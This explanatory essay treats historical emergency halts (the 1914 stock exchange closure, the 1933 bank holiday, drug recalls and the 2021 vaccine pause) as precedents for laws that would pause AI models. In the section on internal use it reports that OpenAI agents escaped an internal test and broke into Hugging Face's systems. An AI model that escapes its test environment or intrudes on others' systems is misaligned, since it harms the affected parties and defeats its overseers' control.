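# Emergency halts in other industries as precedents for pausing AI

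## What an emergency halt is and why AI policy looks to other industries

An emergency halt is an order or agreement that stops an activity at short notice because of a suspected danger, with resumption expected or at least possible. Stock exchanges, aviation authorities, drug regulators, nuclear regulators and scientists have all used such halts. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the airliner's second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The rules for halting AI are far less settled. No standing US law specifies who may halt a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the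 seven fully sets out how to coordinate a halt or when operation may resume.

The European Union goes further than the United States. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme measure available to the regulator. The Commission has held its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and intends to use them only when talks with a provider are not enough. Article 93 covers the supply of a model to customers and does not mention training.

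People who want a fuller arrangement have mostly looked to older industries for precedents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it fails safety tests. He also thinks AI may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, which would call for harsher measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above agreed thresholds, and borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons control and financial regulation. Perez draws on escalators, chemical plants and railways.

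AI policy borrows from other industries partly because there is little experience with halting AI systems. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, no person or mechanism had stopped the system.

### Halts, bans, slowdowns and licenses

A ban ends an activity with no expectation that it will resume. A slowdown lets the activity continue at a lower rate. In AI, deliberately slowing the development of frontier models is usually called "pacing." Licensing prevents anyone from starting an activity until an authority approves, whereas a halt interrupts an activity that was already lawfully under way.

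Real proposals mix these tools. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills before the US Congress in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow (a slowdown) and require enough human oversight to effectively ban fully automated AI research. The draft also contains a true halting power, which the sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes as an emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." According to Hashim and colleagues, that authority would start almost immediately, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. A halting power is presumably easier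 to start early because, unlike a license, it does not need finished technical standards.

For a *standby* halt, people decide before the emergency what will trigger it, who has authority over it and how it will proceed. The clearest case is the stock market circuit breaker, which stops trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Most halts are only partly standby. In 2019, the FAA already had the statutory power to ground aircraft, but officials still had to judge whether the evidence justified using it. A vague promise to stop is weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy on pausing at 25 percent because it had promised to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause or how it would proceed.

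Chatham House, the London policy institute, found the same need for preparation in three past crises. It says governments responded quickly to the financial crisis of 2007–08 because central banks, finance ministries and emergency powers already existed. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, by contrast, central advice did not reach some British hospital trusts early enough, so each improvised by shutting down its own computer systems as a precaution.

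### Six features of a halt

Six features are enough to describe and compare most halts. The table applies them to the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) described it in July 2026. The bill's sponsor has since revised it, and Congress has not passed it, but it shows what a fairly complete design looks like.

| Feature | Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
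|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event, measurement or evidence justifies the halt? | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
| Halting authority | Who may order it? | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Scope | What stops, and what may continue? | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model |
| Detection of violations | How would anyone know that the activity had continued? | Annual audits, incident reports, and outside verifiers with access to the largest developers' records |
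| Exit criterion | On what condition or date may the activity resume? | When the developer meets the order's conditions or the risk passes; otherwise the order lapses after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) |
| Who bears the cost | Who pays for lost business, and for a mistaken halt? | The developer, with no provision for compensation |

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack by the model or its escape from human control. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

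Lawmakers disagree about who should have the power to halt AI. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a rival bill that would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. A halt order is of little use without that ability, but lawmakers still have to decide who may use it.

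Perez also asks whose knowledge counts, which bears on both the trigger for a halt and the authority to order one. Any passer-by can see that an escalator has trapped someone, but far fewer people can judge whether a model's safeguards have failed. Many of them work for the model's developer.

Detection matters because of leakage, which is when a halted activity continues through other people, in other places or under another name. A company that kept using a halted AI model internally might leave outsiders much less to see than an airline that kept flying grounded jets, which would be hard to hide.

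### Two clocks

The speed of a halt has two parts, the time from warning to halt and the time from halt to resumption, and these can differ greatly. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and lifted the order 20 months later. It is also debatable which event counts as the warning. If it was the first crash, in October 2018, the time from warning to halt was more than four months.

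Preparation mostly shortens the time from warning to halt, though a procedure can also add delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, about as long as the FAA took to ground the whole fleet. The time from halt to resumption depends more on the criterion for ending the halt and on how long it takes to find and check a remedy. The two periods probably affect each other, since an official who expects a long closure has a reason to hesitate before ordering it.

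### False halts, missed halts and the cost of waiting

Anyone with the authority to order a halt can stop something safe (a false halt) or fail to stop something dangerous (a missed halt). Perez shows that both mistakes occur even with escalator stop buttons. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can make riders fall, so Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons.

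A simple rule for weighing one mistake against the other is to stop when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose an AI model may have a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage, and permanently withdrawing the model would cost $200 million. Under this rule, the developer should withdraw the model only if the probability of the flaw is above 20 percent. At 5 percent, the expected harm is $50 million, so the developer should keep the model available.

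The answer changes if the developer can resume service after a halt. Suppose the developer can instead pause the model for a month at a cost of $20 million, and engineers will learn in that month whether the flaw is real. If it is not, the developer resumes service; otherwise, it withdraws the model and pays the further $200 million.

| Probability that the flaw is real | Expected harm if nobody stops | Cost of withdrawing for good | Expected cost of pausing to check | Cheapest course |
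|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $200 million | $22 million | Carry on |
| 5% | $50 million | $200 million | $30 million | Pause |
| 30% | $300 million | $200 million | $80 million | Pause |

The probability at which it makes sense to pause falls from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. If authorities paused every time the probability was 5 percent, 19 in 20 pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary, but each would still have been the right decision on the evidence available. The number of unnecessary pauses is therefore a poor measure of whether an authority is overcautious.

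The example optimistically assumes that the pause starts before any damage occurs, that the engineers reach the right answer in a month, and that somebody can estimate the probability. The last assumption matters most when the possible harm is very large. With $100 billion at stake instead of $1 billion, a pause would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in 5,000. Almost any suspicion would meet that threshold, so people would instead argue about whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities at all.

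Stopping can also create new dangers, in addition to losing revenue. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the kind of release its operators are trying to prevent. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters fighting a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, which had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, if an AI model were shut down overnight, security teams that rely on it to find software flaws would lose that help.

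Preparing for an emergency halt has value even if the emergency never comes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a real $1 billion danger, and that without a settled procedure the halt would come too late half the time. A standby arrangement that always worked in time would save an expected $5 million a year, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that, even though there would be about a 90 percent chance that nobody used it in ten years. A reliable halt also makes it more reasonable to continue an activity while the evidence is thin, because the activity can still be stopped later.

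### What a halt on AI could stop

"Halting an AI model" can mean at least four things. The earliest halt would stop the **training run**, the long computation that produces the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can usually save a run partway and restart it later, so a short halt need not destroy the work, but expensive computers may sit idle or move to other projects.

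A halt could also cover a developer's internal use of its models. Developers test and use new models before releasing them, so keeping a model off the market does not remove the risk from internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through other software) escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Perez points out that the software agents work through is a practical place to stop them. Canceling an agent's passwords and digital keys cuts off its actions, whatever the model produces.

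Stopping **public access** means shutting off the apps and connections that customers use to reach a model on the developer's computers. This can happen within hours, but it can cut off more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The last possibility is to stop the **release of weights**, the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download. This halt has to come before publication, because removing the file from the developer's site afterward doesn't prevent people who have already downloaded it from running the model and sharing copies.

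## Closing stock markets and banks by decree, 1914 and 1933

The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for a week. Circuit breakers did not yet exist, and the people who ordered these halts worked out most of the procedure as they went along. The Exchange's Governing Committee had the authority to close it but had no rules for when to do so or how to reopen. Roosevelt's authority to close the banks was doubtful.

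### The morning of July 31, 1914

As Europe went to war in late July 1914, stock exchanges closed in Vienna and Berlin on July 29, in Paris on July 30 and in London on the morning of July 31. That left New York as the only major market where frightened investors could still sell. Europeans owned many American securities. British investors alone held about $3 billion of railway shares and bonds, according to MoneyWeek's *12 December 1914*.

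Besides falling prices, the United States faced the danger of losing its gold. Under the gold standard, a foreigner who sold American shares could demand payment in gold, and US banks held much less gold than they owed. The Federal Reserve, the country's new central bank, existed in law but had not yet opened its regional banks. *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber, 2003) explains how the strain appeared in the exchange rate. A British pound normally cost about $4.87. Above roughly $4.88, it was cheaper to ship gold to London than to buy pounds, and by July 31 the price had reached $4.98.

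*The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (Noble, 1915), by the Exchange's president, describes how the Exchange closed. On July 30, a 50-stock average fell about 8 percent. Leading bankers met the Exchange's officers that afternoon and advised them to wait. Overnight, brokerage firms across the country sent messages urging the Exchange to close. The Governing Committee met at nine the next morning, an hour before trading was due to start. Officials told the employee who rang the opening gong not to ring it without the president's personal order. They kept a telephone line open to a meeting of bankers but hung up at 9:45, when the bankers were still undecided. The committee meeting ended at 9:56, after a large majority of the 36 members present (out of 42) voted to close the Exchange until further notice.

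Noble insists that the Exchange acted "on its own responsibility." Silber cites the 1931 memoir of William McAdoo, Treasury Secretary in 1914, which says McAdoo suggested closing in a message that reached the Exchange at 9:30 through the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. The two accounts are compatible, since the committee still had to vote. But Noble had a reason to play down Washington's part, because he was arguing that the government should not control exchanges, as officials would have acted too slowly.

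It is also uncertain whether prices would have collapsed. Noble thought that half an hour of trading would have ruined brokers and then banks. Silber doubts this, citing a smaller New York exchange that did open for half an hour that morning. Of the six stocks that traded there, two rose, two were unchanged and two fell, the worst by 4.4 percent. This evidence is thin because only a few hundred shares of each stock changed hands, and European sellers probably would not have sent their orders there.

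### Leakage into New Street

The Governing Committee put a Committee of Five in charge of the crisis, and the five soon had full power over the members' business. Their main policy was to treat the closing prices of July 30 as the official value of every stock. Brokers had borrowed heavily against their shares, and if banks had used lower prices, they would have demanded more collateral or called in the loans. On August 12, the committee began letting members trade through the Exchange's clearing house, the office that settled transactions, at or above those prices. Its rule said members "may" send their orders there. A few took this to mean they could also trade privately, so within days the committee changed the word to "must."

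The committee had no formal power over anyone else, so it relied on persuasion. Auctioneers stopped selling securities, and most newspapers agreed not to publish regular price lists. When an outside firm resisted, the committee appealed to the big banks, which could call in loans almost anywhere in the financial world.

Trading continued outside the Exchange anyway, and by mid-August a crowd was meeting from ten to three each day in New Street, behind the building. The committee barred members from processing New Street trades and urged banks to ignore the prices made there. Informal cash dealing had also continued during the Exchange's only earlier crisis closure, which lasted ten days in 1873.

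Those prices survived because the committee secretly tracked them. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, found them in the committee's records, which included clippings from the *Morning Telegraph*, a theater and horse racing paper that published prices the financial press would not. He studied 71 stocks between August 25 and October 26. In late August, their prices were almost the same as on July 30. They were about 2.5 percent lower in September and just under 9 percent lower in late October, when the war news was worse. Trading was also more expensive than usual. The average gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was 2.47 percent, compared with 1.34 percent on the Exchange before it closed.

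The leak was small. New Street typically handled 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day that autumn, while the same stocks had averaged about 250,000 a day on the Exchange in the month before the closure. Noble, who had spent months trying to contain the street market, concluded that it did more good than harm because people who badly needed cash could get it. He thought a total ban might have led to some kind of explosion. This suggests that some leakage is acceptable when a halt is meant to prevent a panic, because a few thousand quiet sales do not start one.

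Silber infers from the New Street prices that the danger of a crash had passed by the end of August. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Europeans would have found it hard to sell in New Street, and so the mass selling that everyone feared could not happen there. Silber answers that buyers knew about that threat and would have offered less if they had taken it seriously.

### Reopening the Exchange in stages

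Silber argues that the Exchange stayed closed until December because McAdoo wanted to keep gold in the country until the Federal Reserve's regional banks opened on November 16. The evidence for McAdoo's motive is mostly circumstantial, including newspaper reports that he was using his influence to keep the Exchange shut. Noble puts more weight on trade. Rising American exports meant Europeans needed dollars, and in mid-November the pound fell below $4.90, the level at which shipping gold to Britain's new depository in Canada stopped being worthwhile. In practice, the exchange rate came close to being a criterion for reopening, though nobody had written one down.

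The committee then reopened the market in steps, starting with securities that few foreigners owned.

| Date | What could trade | Price restriction |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 1914 | Listed stocks, through the clearing house only | Nothing below the July 30 close |
| September | Bonds and unlisted stocks, under supervising committees | Prices subject to committee control |
| November 16 | Unlisted stocks, on the outdoor "Curb" market | None |
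| November 28 | Listed bonds, on the Exchange floor | Minimum prices |
| December 12 | Listed stocks not widely held abroad, on the floor | Minimum prices, on average two or three dollars below the last close |
| December 15 | All listed stocks, on the floor | Minimum prices, until April 1, 1915 |

On December 15, sooner than planned, the committee moved the last stocks from the clearing house to the trading floor, because orders had overwhelmed the clearing house staff the day before and prices were rising. It kept the minimum prices so that bad war news would not force it to consider closing again.

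Two other things helped the closure hold. Congress had expanded an emergency currency scheme in early August, allowing banks to obtain more than $1 billion in new notes against their assets. They used less than $400 million, and Silber considers the scheme much more important than the closure in preventing a banking panic. The brokers also had a strong reason to obey, since many expected to be ruined if trading resumed too early. Much of the hardship fell on their clerks. Most firms cut pay or dismissed staff, and by May 1915 more than 1,700 people had applied to a Wall Street relief committee for help.

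Noble was proud of the closure but warned against using it as a precedent. He expected people in financial trouble to demand another one in every ordinary crisis, and thought giving in would be "utterly disastrous."

### The state bank holidays of 1933

In 1933, governors tried closing banks one state at a time, which made the panic worse. The trouble began with a failing Detroit bank, the Union Guardian Trust Company. *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969) is an insider's account by the then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks. A proposed rescue required Henry Ford to let other creditors be repaid ahead of $7.5 million that his company had on deposit. On February 13, Ford refused and said that if the trust company closed, he would withdraw $25 million from the city's other main bank the next morning. On February 14,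 Michigan's governor declared a "bank holiday," closing every bank in the state.

People elsewhere took this as proof that their own banks were unsafe, and they quickly withdrew their money. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) reports that currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on February 8 to $7.25 billion on March 8. The governors of Ohio and Indiana saw the danger and publicly denied planning holidays of their own. Researchers who study stock market halts call this danger the magnet effect, in which people who expect a halt hurry to do what it is meant to stop.

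Other states then declared bank holidays, beginning with Maryland. According to the Cato Institute, Federal Reserve officials failed to obtain a national holiday, then pressed New York's governor for a state one. Once New York's banks closed, banks elsewhere could not stay open for long. By the evening of March 4, the day of Roosevelt's inauguration, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

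### A wartime law and a one-day statute

Roosevelt replaced this patchwork with a single order. At 1 a.m. on March 6, he proclaimed a national bank holiday through March 9 and suspended all banking transactions. The proclamation, reprinted in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, relies on section 5(b) of a wartime statute of October 1917, although the country was at peace. The passage it quotes let the president regulate foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold, silver and currency, but did not mention ordinary loans or transfers between accounts, which the proclamation also stopped.

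Congress dealt with both problems on March 9 by passing the Emergency Banking Act the same day it received it. Section 1 "approved and confirmed" everything the president and the Treasury Secretary had done under the 1917 law since March 4. Section 2 rewrote the old power so that it covered payments by banks and applied in any national emergency the president declared. Congress would hardly have needed these provisions if the original authority had been clear. The holiday had therefore run for about three days on doubtful authority, probably too short a time for anyone to win a court ruling against it.

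The Act also let officials sort the banks while Roosevelt kept them closed for a few more days. Banks that the Treasury judged sound would get a license to reopen. Those short of capital could sell shares to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency. A bank with damaged assets could go to a conservator, who would protect its remaining assets, perhaps let depositors withdraw part of their money, and prepare the bank for reorganization or liquidation.

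Raymond Moley, a Roosevelt adviser, had worked on the bill with Treasury officials, but its sections on conservators and federal share purchases predated the new administration, according to the editors of Awalt's memoir. The Act's emergency currency was modeled on the notes used in 1914. Badger writes in *How FDR saved US* that "there was no Plan B" if depositors had gone on withdrawing money after the banks reopened.

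### Why depositors brought their money back

On Sunday, March 12, Roosevelt explained the plan in a fifteen-minute radio address. Licensed banks would open on Monday in the twelve cities with Federal Reserve Banks, on Tuesday in other cities with recognized clearing houses, and in smaller places from Wednesday on. He assured listeners that their money was safer "in a reopened bank than under the mattress."

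On Monday, people lined up to redeposit cash. By the end of March, they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February. When the stock market reopened on March 15, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading shares, rose 15.34 percent, its largest one-day gain on record. The rise reflected almost two weeks of news, but Silber calculated that it was still, only narrowly, statistically significant after allowing for the missed trading days.

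The reason people believed the reopened banks were sound is less obvious. Officials could not have examined thousands of banks properly in a week. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, argued that officials had no standards for deciding which banks to reopen and little current information about them.

Silber argues that the inspections mattered less than an unofficial guarantee. The Act let the Federal Reserve Banks issue new currency against a commercial bank's assets, so a licensed bank could pay everyone who asked. The Reserve Banks were nervous about lending on poor assets. On March 11, the Treasury Secretary sent the New York Reserve Bank a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover the Reserve Banks' losses. The public did not know about the telegram, but the *New York Times* reported that bankers believed the government now guaranteed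 deposits in reopened banks, "not officially but morally." Silber concludes that the country in effect had 100 percent deposit insurance.

The national holiday calmed depositors because Roosevelt promised cash to back each bank he licensed to reopen. Michigan's governor had frightened them by closing the state's banks without offering any new reason to trust them. Once people knew they could get their money, few wanted to withdraw it, so banks needed little of the new currency.

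The evidence about what ordinary depositors were thinking is weaker. As Silber acknowledges, most Americans did not read the *New York Times*, and many may have trusted Roosevelt's voice on the radio. The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore credit neither the speech nor the holiday with the economy's turnaround. They argue that share prices recovered later in 1933 because Roosevelt let the dollar fall in value. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump on March 15. Their argument may well explain the months of rising prices that followed, but it does not explain why people returned cash in March.

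### The cost of delay and the banks that stayed shut

The national bank holiday came very late. Roosevelt proclaimed it twenty days after Michigan closed its banks, and most of the $1.78 billion increase in currency held by the public occurred in that time. Awalt had seen conditions worsening after the November 1932 election and asked a senator to alert Roosevelt, but saw no result. The outgoing and incoming presidents were barely cooperating, and Silber describes a vacuum of leadership in which neither the Federal Reserve nor the Reconstruction Finance Corporation would take responsibility for lending to troubled banks. An earlier national halt might have prevented much of the run, but only if it had come with the same backing for the banks that reopened.

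The holiday also left many depositors without their money. When the first round of licensing ended on April 12, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. Some could hope to reopen after reorganization, but many of the closed banks never did. The guarantee that restored confidence in the licensed banks did not protect depositors at unlicensed ones.

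## Recalling medicines and pausing vaccines, from 1937

Roosevelt could close every American bank with one proclamation because officials knew where the banks were. A medicine is harder to stop once it has shipped, because the bottles end up in thousands of pharmacies and homes. In the fall of 1937, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to track down a poisonous medicine almost bottle by bottle.

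### The search for Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors already used sulfanilamide safely, as a tablet or powder, to treat streptococcal infections. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and that no law required a toxicity test. From early September, the company sent out 633 shipments. The elixir caused kidney failure and killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

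Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths only on October 14, from a New York physician. When its inspectors reached Massengill, the company had already sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second message, which warned that the elixir "may be dangerous to life."

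Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They worked from Massengill's shipping records to the sales slips of individual drugstores, and checked 20,000 slips at one establishment. A salesman in Texas did not tell them where his stock had gone until state authorities jailed him. A Georgia druggist said he had dispensed only six ounces from a returned gallon, to a patient who was fine. An inspector at Massengill's headquarters found 12 ounces missing from that gallon, and further questioning in Georgia identified two more buyers, both of whom had died.

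The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons distributed, or about 98 percent. (EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* gives 228 gallons by the end of October.) Less than six gallons killed more than a hundred people. Victims were typically ill for one to three weeks, so many of those who died had probably taken the elixir before the search began.

The FDA's legal position was weak because selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal. The FDA made 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution," Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to ensure it was recovered. The owner later pleaded guilty to 174 counts, and the company paid more than half a million dollars in claims.

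A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress strengthened it, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act did not let the FDA order drug recalls.

### Voluntary recalls and compulsory clinical holds

Companies still carry out most US drug recalls voluntarily. The FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026) defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that, in the agency's view, violates the law. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, such as hand sanitizer containing methanol. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a remote chance of causing serious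 harm. Class III covers products unlikely to harm anyone. Each recall's plan specifies its "depth", meaning whether it stops at wholesalers, extends to retailers or reaches the people using the product.

The FDA can order recalls of adulterated food, medical devices, tobacco and biological products such as vaccines, but not of most drugs. Congress made an exception for controlled substances in 2018, in response to the opioid crisis. Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* notes that Congress had not granted any such power a decade earlier, in response to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. For other drugs, the FDA can ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, go to court for a seizure or an injunction. According to FDA guidance, companies usually recall a defective batch to avoid court action.

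Companies do not always act quickly when asked to recall a product. In early 2017, the FDA asked a homeopathic company to recall teething products that contained inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a toxic plant. The professional society RAPS reported that the company had still not agreed a month later, and it began a recall only in April. The health secretary can also suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an "imminent hazard," but has very rarely done so. The standard example is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug.

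The FDA has much firmer control over drugs that are still in trials. A **clinical hold** is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can give the order by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The company may not enroll anyone new and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. Once the company has fully answered the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to reply.

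A clinical hold is therefore close to a complete standby halt, although regulators can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In September 2020, AstraZeneca stopped its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British volunteer fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one stayed on hold until October 23.

### Tylenol and Vioxx

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. The bottles came from two factories, which suggested that the poisoner had tampered with them in stores. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, first recalled the affected lots. On October 5, it recalled the capsules nationwide, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

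No regulator forced the company to recall Tylenol nationwide. Its chairman, James Burke, later said that federal officials had at first advised against it. The FBI worried about encouraging the poisoner, and the FDA about alarming the public. Investigators found poisoned bottles only around Chicago, so nearly everything the company withdrew was safe, but nobody could have known that in advance. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35 percent to under 10 percent, but it regained most of the loss within a year of returning in tamper-resistant packaging. The new seals gave customers a visible reason to trust the product again, much as the Treasury's licenses had done for the banks in 1933. But after another cyanide death in 1986, the company stopped selling Tylenol in capsules.

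The halt of Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, came much later than it could have. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. The following year, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4 percent of those taking Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after a second trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking Vioxx as in those taking a placebo.

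David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the extra risk seen in trials to the number of Americans who had taken the drug, so their estimate depends on ordinary patients resembling trial volunteers. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the existing trials and concluded that the danger was evident by the end of 2000. If they were right, most of that harm was avoidable. Vioxx earned about $2.5 billion in 2003, so Merck had strong financial reasons to keep doubting the evidence. It eventually paid $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17–15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

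Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so nobody could tell from a doctor's report of a single case whether Vioxx was to blame.

### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

The side effect that interrupted the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine was much easier to spot. It combined blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The two rarely occur together, so a handful of cases stood out in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the national database of suspected side effects. The risk later turned out to be about four cases per million doses, so low that a trial could hardly have established it. Johnson & Johnson had paused its own trial in October 2020 after one volunteer developed this kind of clot, but investigators could not link that one case to the vaccine.

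On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of blood clots among more than 6.8 million doses, all in women aged 18 to 48. Their second reason for the pause was that doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. The agencies set no numerical threshold for ending the pause, which was to last until CDC's advisers had reviewed the cases and the FDA had considered their analysis.

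Pausing the vaccine caused relatively little disruption because Americans had alternatives. It had accounted for less than 5 percent of US shots by then, according to *Statement by Jeff Zients, White House COVID-19 Response Coordinator* (2021).

Ten days later, the advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) justified this with an estimate that resuming at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. The balance was much closer for women under 50, for whom a million doses would prevent six deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause seven clotting cases. The four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for these women. The FDA added a warning about the clots to the vaccine's fact sheets, and use resumed.

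The risk looked larger as evidence accumulated:

| Date of decision | Confirmed or reported cases | Doses given | Cases per million doses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13, 2021 | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 | Pause |
| April 23, 2021 | 15 | 8.0 million | 1.9 | Resume with a warning |
| December 2021 | 54 | 14.1 million | 3.8 | CDC recommends other vaccines first |
| May 2022 | 60 | About 18.6 million | 3.2 | FDA restricts use |

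Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, recorded nine deaths by the time the final decision limited the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another. They also found that the share of cases that were fatal had not fallen after the pause, and that none of the patients who died had received intravenous heparin. The treatment advice may have helped some survivors, but it does not seem to have made the condition less deadly.

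### Did the pause damage public confidence?

The pause directly prevented very few clots. At the earlier pace of vaccination, Americans would have received about 1.6 million doses in those ten days. At the rates known by December 2021, those doses would have caused about six clotting cases and one death. Even a small fall in vaccination could therefore have led to more deaths than the pause directly prevented.

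People lost confidence in this vaccine. Hamel, Lopes and colleagues (2021) found in *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* that 46 percent of adults were confident it was safe, compared with 69 percent for each of its two rivals. Vague wording may have made matters worse. For *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed people a CDC page that mentioned "a small number of reports." In a group chosen for its neutral or negative views of vaccines, 69 percent guessed there had been at least 100 cases.

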